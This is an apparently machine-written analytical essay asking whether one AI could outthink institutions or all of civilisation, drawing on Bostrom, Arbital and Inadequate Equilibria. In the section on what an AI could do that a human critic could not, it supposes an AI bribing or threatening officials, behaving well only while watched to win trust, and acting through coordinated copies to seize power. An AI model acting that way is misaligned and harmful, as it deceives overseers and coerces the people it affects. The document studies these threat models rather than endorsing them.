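# Can a single AI outthink civilisation, and how high is the bar?

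## What it would mean for one AI to outthink civilisation

An AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of intellectual work is usually called a superintelligence. People who study its risks disagree about how far it could get against human opposition. Some think governments, companies and markets reason so poorly that one capable system could outmanoeuvre them all. Others think an AI could outperform people, or even whole organisations, and still be far from able to overcome a civilisation that owns the factories, learns from its defeats and has AI of its own.

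People disagree partly because "outthink" can refer to feats of very different difficulty. An AI clears the expert bar if it performs better than the best individual human in a field, for example by forecasting next year's inflation more accurately than the best economist alive. It clears the institution bar if it performs better than a particular organised group at that group's own task. An AI would do this by recommending interest rates that kept inflation closer to target than the rates a central bank chooses with its committee, large research staff and confidential data. It clears the civilisation bar if it prevails over the rest of the world, including its institutions, resources and other AI systems, when they resist. An AI trying to seize control of the money supply, for example, would have to succeed even if governments froze accounts, cut the power to data centres, arrested accomplices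 and set other AI systems to work against it.

An institution's mistake is exploitable if an outsider who sees it can profit from it, and many mistakes are not. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), gives the example of companies whose share price jumps as soon as they dismiss a chief executive. Many traders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake, but they couldn't make money by correcting it, so it persisted.

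### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for a position from which an agent could clear the civilisation bar is a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from chapter 5 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology or other means large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (Bostrom, quoted in Sotala, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, 2018). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. A power with an unbeatable army would not meet this definition if it had no answer to one hidden missile submarine.

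Domination is in one respect a higher bar than destruction. The EA Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. Someone who only wants to destroy needs a plan that works once, and need not survive it. Sotala observes that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. He therefore defines a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

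The threshold also depends on the era, because an advantage is relative to what opponents can do. A weapon that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter debated a more recent case, the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945. One member thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept replenishing its stock. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that in 1945 it had a good air force to meet the bombers. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, a small group within it would have found it hard. The question can't be settled, but even a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in existence did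 not clearly guarantee dominance. The threshold has since risen. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for a race between states to build superintelligence, argues that the winner would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect can exceed human intelligence, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) reproduce his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

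Each form suits different work. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Collectives do best when a job splits into parts, though their members must spend time communicating. Hardware leaves a lot of room for speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a microprocessor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster. But faster thinking does not shorten a drug trial in which patients must take a medicine for years. Quality is the hardest to picture. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which a chimpanzee could not close with any amount of extra time. He also held that each form could eventually build the others, so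 that all of them could reach the same results in the long run.

Companies and states are already collectives of smaller intellects, which raises the question of whether they count as the collective form. A participant in the discussion pointed out that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any living person. Bostrom's definition excludes them by comparing a new collective with existing ones, so the threshold depends on how capable organisations already are.

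*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a standard for superintelligence with a fixed date. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times faster. Without the fixed date, the human side would keep improving, and humanity could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one. A group of that size is comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, so a system that met this standard would be far above the institution bar. Whether it would be above the civilisation bar remains open, because the experts in the comparison are working on a problem, not trying to switch the AI off.

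### Relative efficiency

Arbital calls an agent efficient relative to you in some domain if you can neither predict its errors nor find a better strategy for its goals than the one it chose. People often argue about a superior mind by pointing to some error it would make, but such arguments fail if the mind is efficient relative to them in that domain.

The epistemic half of the definition concerns beliefs. Suppose the agent estimates an unknown quantity *X* as *A*, and let *I* stand for everything you know, including the estimate. Epistemic efficiency then amounts to

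E[*A* − *X* | *I*] = 0.

You expect the AI's error to be zero on average, so you have no reason to adjust its estimate up or down, even though the actual error may be enormous. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact figure, but you should not expect to be able to predict that it will guess 10% too high, because the AI could use the same reasoning and would already have corrected its estimate. Arbital compares this with the short-term prices of heavily traded shares, which are sometimes badly wrong and yet very hard to beat.

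The instrumental half is that the agent's chosen strategy does at least as well by the agent's own goals as the best strategy you can think of within the domain. This is true of a modern chess program relative to an ordinary player. When the program makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital applies the same reasoning to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If somebody predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think plan Y would yield more paperclips, then either it will not follow X, or Y has a flaw you missed, or X is better than it seems.

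Neither half implies omniscience or guarantees success. Some forecasting error can't be eliminated, because the information is unavailable or the process is random. Even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin is wrong half the time. Genewein and colleagues add that physics and computational complexity limit every intelligent system. Instrumental efficiency compares the agent's strategy with what you would have done in its place, so an efficient agent can still fail. A chess program that starts without its queen and both rooks may choose every move better than you could and still lose.

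A commenter beneath the Arbital entry offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that the AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than humans at predicting the remaining error in its own estimates. If a human could foresee such an error, the AI could foresee it too and would have removed it. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, which fails wherever people hold information that the AI lacks. For example, the members of a central bank's committee know how they intend to vote tomorrow, while an outsider, however intelligent, has to estimate it. People who resist an AI would have good reason to keep such secrets.

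Another commenter objects that efficiency is the wrong threshold to watch, because a system that is smarter in only some ways may already be valuable or dangerous. Arbital accepts part of this objection elsewhere, treating efficiency relative to the whole of human civilisation as sufficient but not necessary for a range of worrying abilities.

### Strategically superhuman agents

Sotala suggested in 2018 that an AI that fell short of superintelligence might still be dangerous if it had a few "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a paper from early 2025, focuses on a single broad skill, strategic action in the real world. It proposes watching for strategically superhuman agents, which are AI agents that, with the resources they have, outdo even the most capable human groups at this skill.

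The skills are those of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen. They include predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading and manipulating them, building coalitions, delegating, and acquiring resources under plans that run for years and adapt to events. The proposal uses this milestone rather than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, because many of a general system's abilities have no bearing on who controls the future. For example, an AI that cannot turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand can pay someone to turn it. In the proposal's terms, humanity has "lost the game" as soon as such an agent exists without either goals compatible with human interests or enforced limits on its capabilities.

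One reader observed that people who use AI become better strategists themselves, which raises the standard an agent must beat and might mean that no agent ever meets it. The proposal's author accepted that the standard moves, but expected AI systems to be able to adopt most of the same aids. Another reader imagined a small agent on a laptop, with no money and no limits on it, whose existence plainly would not mean that humanity had lost. The author answered that such an agent is not strategically superhuman, because the definition concerns action in a real situation and an agent without means cannot act on that scale. This answer makes resources part of the definition, so we can no longer judge from an agent's skill alone whether it has reached the threshold. The definition also compares the agent with the best groups of humans, which is a demanding version of the institution bar but still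 short of a contest with everybody at once.

### When many copies count as one agent

Software can run in many places at once, so "one AI" needs a definition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a house whose devices have become a base for computer crime. They have run identical copies of one company's model, modules from another company and some small models that have since shut down. The identical copies could count as one agent, or as 18 agents with separate tasks and memories. *The Pando Problem* traces such puzzles to assumptions about individuality that people take from human experience, where one body has one mind. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. The grove is in a sense one organism, but felling one tree does not fell the others.

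A single agent is one AI system pursuing one set of goals, whether it runs as one process or as many cooperating copies. When asking who could prevail over whom, copies count as one agent only if they share goals and can coordinate. Two copies of a model that bargain for a buyer and a seller have opposing goals, so they are two agents even though their code is identical. Copies that share a goal but cannot exchange messages or anticipate one another will get in each other's way and act more like scattered allies.

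Software may meet both conditions more easily than people do. Every copy can start with the same goals. Genewein and colleagues note that copying preserves memories as well as code, and that similar copies could share what they learn at high bandwidth. They think a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software copies of human brains and argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole, which no company can ask of its staff. But he also expected copies to diverge after copying, and Genewein and colleagues think advanced AI systems may organise themselves as competing specialists in something like a market. In that case, humans would face many agents, some of which might side with them.

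### The two positions

Those who set the bar low argue that a large enough advantage in thinking makes up for almost any lack of resources. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to a superhuman Go player who gives the best human a two-stone head start and still wins. By the same logic, a sufficiently powerful AI with a protein synthesiser and three days' head start could defeat all the world's armed forces. Its opponents would guard only against methods they could imagine, much as someone in the 11th century would not have recognised an air conditioner's blueprint as a way to cool a room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, adds that the institutions such an AI would face often fail even at their own tasks.

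Those who set the bar high argue that power over the world depends mainly on things other than intelligence. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in power. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a superintelligence would face other AI systems only slightly weaker than itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals could close the gap by stealing the leading model, and that slow progress in robotics would delay the weapons needed for victory. In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive, and would command only a modest fraction of world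 output at ten thousand times. He made an exception for a very fast jump in capability that took most of the world by surprise.

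## The argument that institutions are easy to outsmart

People who set the bar low often begin with how badly governments, companies and professions perform their own tasks. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when an outsider can reasonably claim to know better than the experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, praised its insights into how bureaucracies fail, although he and Yudkowsky have not always agreed. The book is not about an AI taking over the world, but it supports the early steps of an argument that is. In full, that argument runs roughly like this:

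1. Large institutions often make serious mistakes at their own tasks and repeat them for years, even when a great deal is at stake.
2. These mistakes come mostly from incentives and from the way the parts of a system fit together, so an institution can't remove them by hiring cleverer staff.
3. An attentive outsider can sometimes see such a mistake using only public information.
4. An AI that thought better than any human would see far more of them, and institutions could not catch up by putting more people on the problem.
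5. Whoever sees an opponent's mistakes can turn them into power over that opponent.
6. The world's defences against an AI consist of institutions of this kind.
7. Therefore a single AI could overcome those defences without being vastly superior to the people who run them.

The argument depends mostly on the step from seeing a mistake to having power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence, takes a similar step when it warns that an agent with a decisive cognitive and strategic edge could make formal checks and balances largely ineffective in practice. Yudkowsky's book supports the claims about mistakes and their causes well, but it also explains why people who see a mistake usually can't gain much from it.

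### Three causes of institutional failure

The simplest cause of institutional failure that Yudkowsky gives is that the people who decide are often not the people who benefit. His examples come mainly from American medicine. A central line is a tube that carries drugs or food into a large vein, and by the book's figures, infections from these tubes once killed 60,000 patients a year in the United States. Hospitals could at least halve the infections by enforcing a five-item checklist, with items such as hand-washing before touching the line, but adoption took many years. Most hospitals did not publish how their patients fared, so patients went to the nearest one that took their insurance, and a hospital that prevented more deaths earned nothing extra. Anaesthetists, however, began to track outcomes, adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate from anaesthesia a hundredfold.

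A second cause is asymmetric information, where one side knows something it can't prove to the other. Suppose a sound used car is worth $10,000, but buyers can't tell which cars have hidden defects, so they offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, which raises the share of defective cars on the market. Buyers lower their offers again, and honest sellers miss deals that would have suited both sides.

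Yudkowsky thinks that sound warnings also get overlooked. For decades, American hospitals gave newborn babies who had to be fed through a vein a formula whose only fat was soybean oil. In a trial that the book cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil after their livers were already damaged. People who knew of such results struggled to get a hearing, because the public and its officials receive many urgent warnings and can't easily tell which are sound. Nobody had run the large study that might have settled the matter.

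Yudkowsky considers bad equilibria the most important cause. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and it can persist even when everyone would prefer a different one. Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because sellers are there, and sellers use it because buyers are there. A rival site might be worth 8 to each user if everybody moved, compared with 5 for Craigslist, but someone who moves alone gets 0 because the new site is empty. So everybody stays, even if they all know that the rival would be better.

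Scientific journals hold their position in the same way. University hiring committees favour publications in prestigious journals because the best researchers publish there, and researchers send their best work there because committees favour it. An editor who required other teams to replicate results before publication would lose papers to other journals. *Moloch’s Toolbox (2/2)*, a later chapter of the book, extends this reasoning to politics by treating venture capitalists and startups as a simpler version of voters and politicians. Traditions persist there because each person's best choice depends on what they believe others will do.

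These failures can happen even when everyone involved is intelligent, so cleverer staff would not fix them. But Yudkowsky picked the examples to illustrate his theory, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. He also warns that anyone who looks for a fault in an institution will find one, and that a single fault is poor evidence that the whole institution is broken. In the medical cases, hospitals also learned to some extent. By 2015 they were adopting hand-washing and similar precautions more widely, and central-line infections had fallen by 43% nationwide.

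### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky uses three terms to distinguish the ways a system can be hard for an outsider to beat. A market price is efficient relative to you if you cannot predict its average change, leaving aside the ordinary return on an investment.

A market is inexploitable if you can't make unusual gains in it, even if some of its prices are plainly wrong. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who wrongly believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 professional investors who expect a fall. If the houses were shares, the investors could borrow some, sell them at the high price and buy them back later for less, and their selling would push the price down. But nobody can borrow a particular family's house and sell it, so the optimists bid against one another and prices stay too high. The investors gain nothing from being right unless they already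 own a house there.

Rules and fees can also keep people from correcting a mistake. At one point in the 2016 American presidential election, odds on the betting site PredictIt implied a 60% chance that Hillary Clinton would win, while odds on the larger site Betfair implied 80%. Anyone free to use both could have bought a dollar payable on a Clinton win for 60 cents on PredictIt and a dollar payable on a Trump win for 20 cents on Betfair, and earned 25% whoever won. But Americans could legally use only PredictIt, which capped each bet at $850 and took a share of profits and withdrawals. Yudkowsky calculated that betting on Clinton there would earn him little more than $30 on average after taxes.

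Adequacy concerns whether a society takes its cheap opportunities to achieve something people want. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has left no obvious opportunity to do so unused. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the usual lightbox did not relieve it. He searched for studies of much brighter light, found none, and hung about 130 bulbs in their home at a cost of roughly $600. Her symptoms then mostly went away. One patient is weak evidence, and he wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. The example matters to the argument because he needed nobody's permission to try the treatment and was not competing with anyone.

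A gap is much harder to close when two parts of a system have gone wrong together. The book describes a simple model in which every research project needs a scientist, who wants citations, and a funder, who wants prestige. If funders wanted to save lives, one scientist willing to give up citations could take on a neglected treatment. But when funders want only prestige, that scientist finds no money, and a lone funder who wants to save lives may find no scientist.

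Yudkowsky also describes a mistake that resembles the argument about AI, which he calls the free energy fallacy ("free energy" means gains that nobody has yet taken). Newcomers notice that an institution does its official job badly, and conclude that they could do it better and take over. But the people inside the institution already compete fiercely for money, prestige and attention, and a newcomer who is better only at the official job will lose that competition.

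### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Some people think companies are already superintelligences. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* describes their reasoning: companies outperform individual humans at many intellectual tasks, and they pursue profit, which is not the same as the good of humanity. The economist Glen Weyl takes a broader view. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and asks people to think of it as a collective system that regulates itself. If these views are right, an AI that took on the world's institutions would be facing other superintelligences.

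Arbital rejects the label because companies are not efficient relative to people. If someone claims that a company could earn 10% more by acting differently, we can't dismiss the claim without examining it, as we could if the company were efficient. Economic theory also doesn't imply that companies choose the best available strategy. If they did, a customer could get the best nuclear plant any human could imagine just by offering a company a well-designed contract. Few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out.

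This passage prompted the comment that rejected efficiency, or being "smarter in every way", as the threshold to watch. The commenter thought it made sense to ask how to align an organisation with human values, and that a good answer might carry over to AI. Arbital's side answered that the concept of efficiency still helps to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things, such as companies.

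Both points seem right, and together they weaken the argument that an institution can be beaten because it makes mistakes. Companies make errors that outsiders can see, so they fall short of Arbital's standard, but they can still be hard to beat. An engineer may correctly identify a mistake in an aircraft maker's strategy and still be unable to build a rival airliner.

### What more minds can and cannot add

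Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that greater numbers help an institution against a cleverer opponent only in tasks that people can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies usually act less cleverly than their cleverest employee.

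AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, makes the point with physics. Ten thousand average physicists working together to invent general relativity for the first time would probably fail where Einstein succeeded. This is a thought experiment, so nobody can check the answer, but a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of finding the solution, and the group recognises it when it appears, the group succeeds with probability

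1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A large group can be likely to succeed even when each member has only a small chance, but not when each member has almost none. If ten thousand people each have a one in a thousand chance, at least one of them is almost certain to succeed, but if each has a one in a billion chance, the chance that anyone succeeds is about one in 100,000.

If *n* people guess a quantity, the average of their guesses has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, where *b* is the bias they all share and *σ*² is the variance of their independent random errors. Averaging ten thousand guesses shrinks the typical random error to a hundredth of that of a single guess, but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If a central bank's economists all learned the same wrong theory, hiring twice as many with the same training would not correct it.

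Experiments with small groups fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several. In a 1932 study of reasoning problems, groups of four did much better than individuals on the problems that somebody solved, partly because members caught one another's errors, but nobody solved the last two. In a 1952 study using puzzles like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. More recent work found that people who had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly assembled groups, which could matter against an AI that lies. These groups were tiny, though, and AI Impacts calls its survey incomplete, so the results are weak evidence about organisations with thousands of staff and years to work.

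A reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, the article with the physicists, objected that a clever enough organisation of ordinary minds might imitate a greater one. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out, because the formula assumes that people work separately and pool only their answers. An organisation can also break a hard problem into steps that ordinary people can manage, if someone finds the right steps. The members of a real profession of ten thousand also vary in ability, and the profession can arrange the others' work around its best member. The limit on quality is then near the best human thinking, and it would matter only against an AI that was clearly better than that.

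### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of an outsider who knew better than an institution was his own judgment of Japan's central bank. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the book's opening chapter, he recalls writing a paper that needed the growth rate of a fully developed economy. He left out Japan because he thought its central bank created far too little money. When there is too little money, people spend less, and because employers rarely cut wages, they may instead produce less and hire fewer workers. Yudkowsky believed the policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth.

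A friend asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population and heavy regulation, and he was not an economist. Yudkowsky replied that he had got the criticism from economists who blogged about monetary policy, above all Scott Sumner, and had judged their arguments sound. He later found that Nobel laureates had made similar criticisms, and that earlier Japanese governments had pressed the Bank to create more money. As he says elsewhere in the book, recognising the right side in a dispute between experts takes much less skill than making the discovery, just as picking the likely winner of a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it.

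Japan changed course in 2013, shortly after this exchange. The new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had campaigned on monetary policy, and the Bank of Japan, under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation), which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this as proof of how far below capacity the economy had been running.

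Official data do not support Yudkowsky's account of Japan's growth. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump of the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over the Bank of Japan. Inflation did not stay near the Bank's 2% target until at least 2022, and a brief jump in prices in 2014 almost certainly came from a rise in sales tax. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had got the episode wrong while using it as one of two main illustrations of how often he could outdo the experts. Barnett did not conclude that the Bank had been wrong to create more money.

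Sumner responded to the criticism that he thought the new policy had raised Japan's real output, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, because in the long run the amount of money in an economy does not affect how much it produces. He pointed out that nominal GDP, the value of output before adjusting for inflation, had grown faster under Kuroda. Share prices had reacted as if investors expected more growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. The shrinking working-age population was also lowering the economy's potential growth, so a steady growth trend could hide a benefit from the policy. Sumner thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

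Barnett largely agreed and accepted that the policy may have had a modest positive effect over several years, but he still thought Yudkowsky had greatly overstated the cost of the old policy. Another participant argued that the theory had never been properly tested, since the Bank had failed to produce the inflation its critics wanted. Barnett answered that if tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial change should have had a large and visible effect.

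On this evidence, Yudkowsky was probably right about which way the Bank should move, but he had no good grounds for the size of the gain. The case therefore supports the argument less than it first appears to. He had found good critics, but then misread the data he thought proved them right. A reader of his chapter also objected that a critic will look wiser than he is if his advice is tested only when respected economists already agree with it. If someone proposes 50 policies, and governments adopt ten of them and eight work, the record looks excellent, even though 30 of the others may have been ideas that any expert would have rejected.

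The case is also an odd example of an institution losing to an outsider, because the people who understood the Bank's mistake were mostly other economists, investors and politicians. The corrections came from other parts of civilisation.

### From knowing better to having power

Even if Yudkowsky had been right in every detail, he would have cleared the institution bar only in thought, by choosing a better monetary policy than the Bank did, and would have had no way to put it into effect. Only the Bank controlled the money supply, and its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. They had already resisted pressure from the national government. Change came through an election and a new governor, and Yudkowsky, who was reading blogs in another country, had no influence on either.

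He could not make money from his opinion either. Investors already knew about the Bank's policy and had priced Japanese shares accordingly, so betting against them offered no special advantage. Share prices shot up once investors learned that the Bank would create more money, and anyone who had foreseen the change before others did could have profited. But that would have required forecasting Japanese politics as well as understanding the Bank's mistake.

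Wrongly believing that one knows better can be expensive. One reader of Barnett's post reported that an unorthodox theory of money had once convinced them that nearly everybody else was mistaken, and that this had cost tens of millions of dollars. An AI that treated every apparent mistake by others as real would run the same risk, although one with well-calibrated beliefs would make this error less often.

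Someone who sees an institution's mistake cannot always turn it into power. Much depends on whether they need anyone's cooperation. A critic who wants to correct a central bank's policy must persuade the committee or replace it, whereas an intruder can take something an institution has failed to guard, such as a poorly protected computer system, without anyone's agreement. We can therefore infer rather little about how well institutions resist intruders from evidence that they choose bad policies, though weak incentives can damage both policy and security.

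### What an AI could do that the critic could not

An AI would differ from a lone critic in more than how well it thinks. It might run as many copies that share the same goals, and each copy might think much faster than a person. AISafety.info observes that people will never program an operating system in one minute, however many of them work together. Arbital adds that an AI could improve its own methods of thought. These advantages could help against each of the obstacles that stopped Yudkowsky, though none is certain to.

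Where officials don't benefit from making a good decision, an AI with money could give them a reason to change their decision by paying them, threatening them or helping their careers. A blogger has nothing to offer the governor of a central bank. But the AI would first have to acquire the money, and an official who takes a bribe risks prison. Arbital points out that company managers face personal legal penalties even when a crime would profit the company, which discourages people from breaking the law for a powerful organisation. The same fear would discourage an AI's human accomplices.

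Institutions that can't tell good advice from bad might learn to trust an AI with a long record of being right. It could advise thousands of officials at once, and some would eventually follow its recommendations without checking them. The AI would then in effect be making their decisions, which no outside critic of the Bank of Japan ever did. Gaining that trust takes time, however, and the AI would need to behave well for as long as people were watching. Officials could also consult other systems.

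Copies of an AI acting together could escape some bad equilibria. Nobody gains by moving alone to an empty marketplace, but a million coordinated buyers and sellers could make it worth joining. The copies would find it harder to change journals or elections, where their influence depends on people accepting them as scientists or voters. A system that no single person can steer is also hard for a newcomer to take over, even a very clever one.

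Speed may help the AI most, because it could act for long periods before slow institutions responded. After the only approved American supplier of fat for intravenous feeding left the market, regulators took about two years to let hospitals import a replacement, while patients went without. An AI that planned in minutes could do a great deal in that time. Governments might well respond faster to an open attack, but only after they noticed it.

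Arbital also describes a more extreme possibility, in which the AI stops dealing with institutions at all. If it could design its own organisms or microscopic machines, or manipulate people far better than any human can, it might gain so strong a position that it no longer needed to bargain. The quality of monetary policy or hospital management would then hardly matter, because the AI would win through new technology or persuasion and might defeat well-run institutions in much the same way as bad ones.

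The book's theory can also be applied to power. Yudkowsky expects easy gains to be rare where many capable people already want the same thing, and more common where few people are looking, as with his wife's lamps. States, parties, companies and criminals compete constantly for money and power, so a newcomer should find few easy opportunities to seize either. But competitors remove only the opportunities they can see. Yudkowsky says markets may be efficient relative to today's fund managers but not relative to a superintelligence, and the same could hold for power. An AI only slightly better than its rivals would find most easy gains already taken, while a far better one might find many that nobody had thought to look for.

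## The argument that civilisation is a much higher bar

People who set the bar high can accept most of what Yudkowsky wrote about hospitals, journals and central banks. They doubt that an AI could turn many institutions' separate mistakes into victory over everybody at once. Civilisation holds knowledge that no single mind can gather, and much of its future is unpredictable even to an excellent forecaster. The people resisting the AI would also use AI, and would start with nearly all the money, machines and territory.

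### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of scattered knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central planning, the idea that one office could direct a whole economy. Experts can write down scientific facts and send them to the planners, but it is much harder to send what a shipper knows about steamers that will sail half empty next week, or what an estate agent knows about houses about to come up for sale. Such facts change from day to day, and many are useful only to somebody on the spot.

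Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers around the world use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine. An AI that tried to direct an economy from one place would be in the planner's position. Better reasoning would not help it much, because it would not have enough facts.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a point close to Hayek's. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. It may have to learn on the job in each industry, and for complex work in each organisation. They compare AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar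 cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress, points out in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The two decades may therefore reflect how much data today's AI needs, and better systems could need less. The group applies the same reasoning to knowledge about society. ChatGPT already held a few hundred million conversations a day when the reply appeared, and a system that learned efficiently from them could pick up much of what Hayek thought no central planner could know.

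People tell chatbots many things they would never report to a planning office. But they can stop if they come to distrust the system, and those organising resistance would have the most reason to stop. An AI could also respond to prices without knowing the causes behind them, as the tin manufacturers do. It could hire people and let them use their local knowledge, as companies do. Hayek's argument therefore works well against an AI that tries to manage everything itself, but less well against one that trades.

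### What groups add to individual ability

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that the intelligence of individuals stopped limiting human achievement long ago. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. From then on, its total resources matter more than how sophisticated each part is. The two computer scientists think humanity passed a similar threshold when it acquired language. Since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown about 10,000-fold, though our brains are the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. On their account, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more previous work.

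One reader replied that achievement depends on both intelligence and resources such as books and instruments, and that only the resources have changed over history. History therefore provides very little evidence about what better brains could do with the tools we have. Another reader noted that two computers able to run the same programs can still differ enormously in speed. Similarly, a group that would eventually find the right answer may find it too late to win a contest.

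Groups can also improve on their members' judgment by voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much. Suppose that an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and that each independently has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. An AI would have to be right on 98 questions out of 100 to match a crowd of people who do only somewhat better than a coin. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

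These figures depend on the voters making their mistakes independently, and real voters don't. To see how much this matters, suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity, that each person's error has variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two people have correlation *ρ*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of (*σ*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). A smaller group of fully independent people would do equally well if its size were

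*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

This is the effective number of judges. However many people join, it can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number out of 101 | Effective number out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 50 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | about 2 |

The formula applies to averages, but it gives a fair idea of the effect on votes. With a correlation of 0.1, Condorcet's 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent voters, whose majority is right only about 73% of the time.

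Copies of one AI face the same problem, probably in a worse form. They learned from the same data in the same way, so a question that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others. No single correlation between their errors applies to all tasks, but if it were 0.5, a million copies would supply no more independent judgment than two fully independent judges. Operators could lower the correlation by giving the copies different instructions and documents, but this wouldn't correct anything that all the copies had learned wrongly. An opponent who found such a shared error could exploit it against every copy at once.

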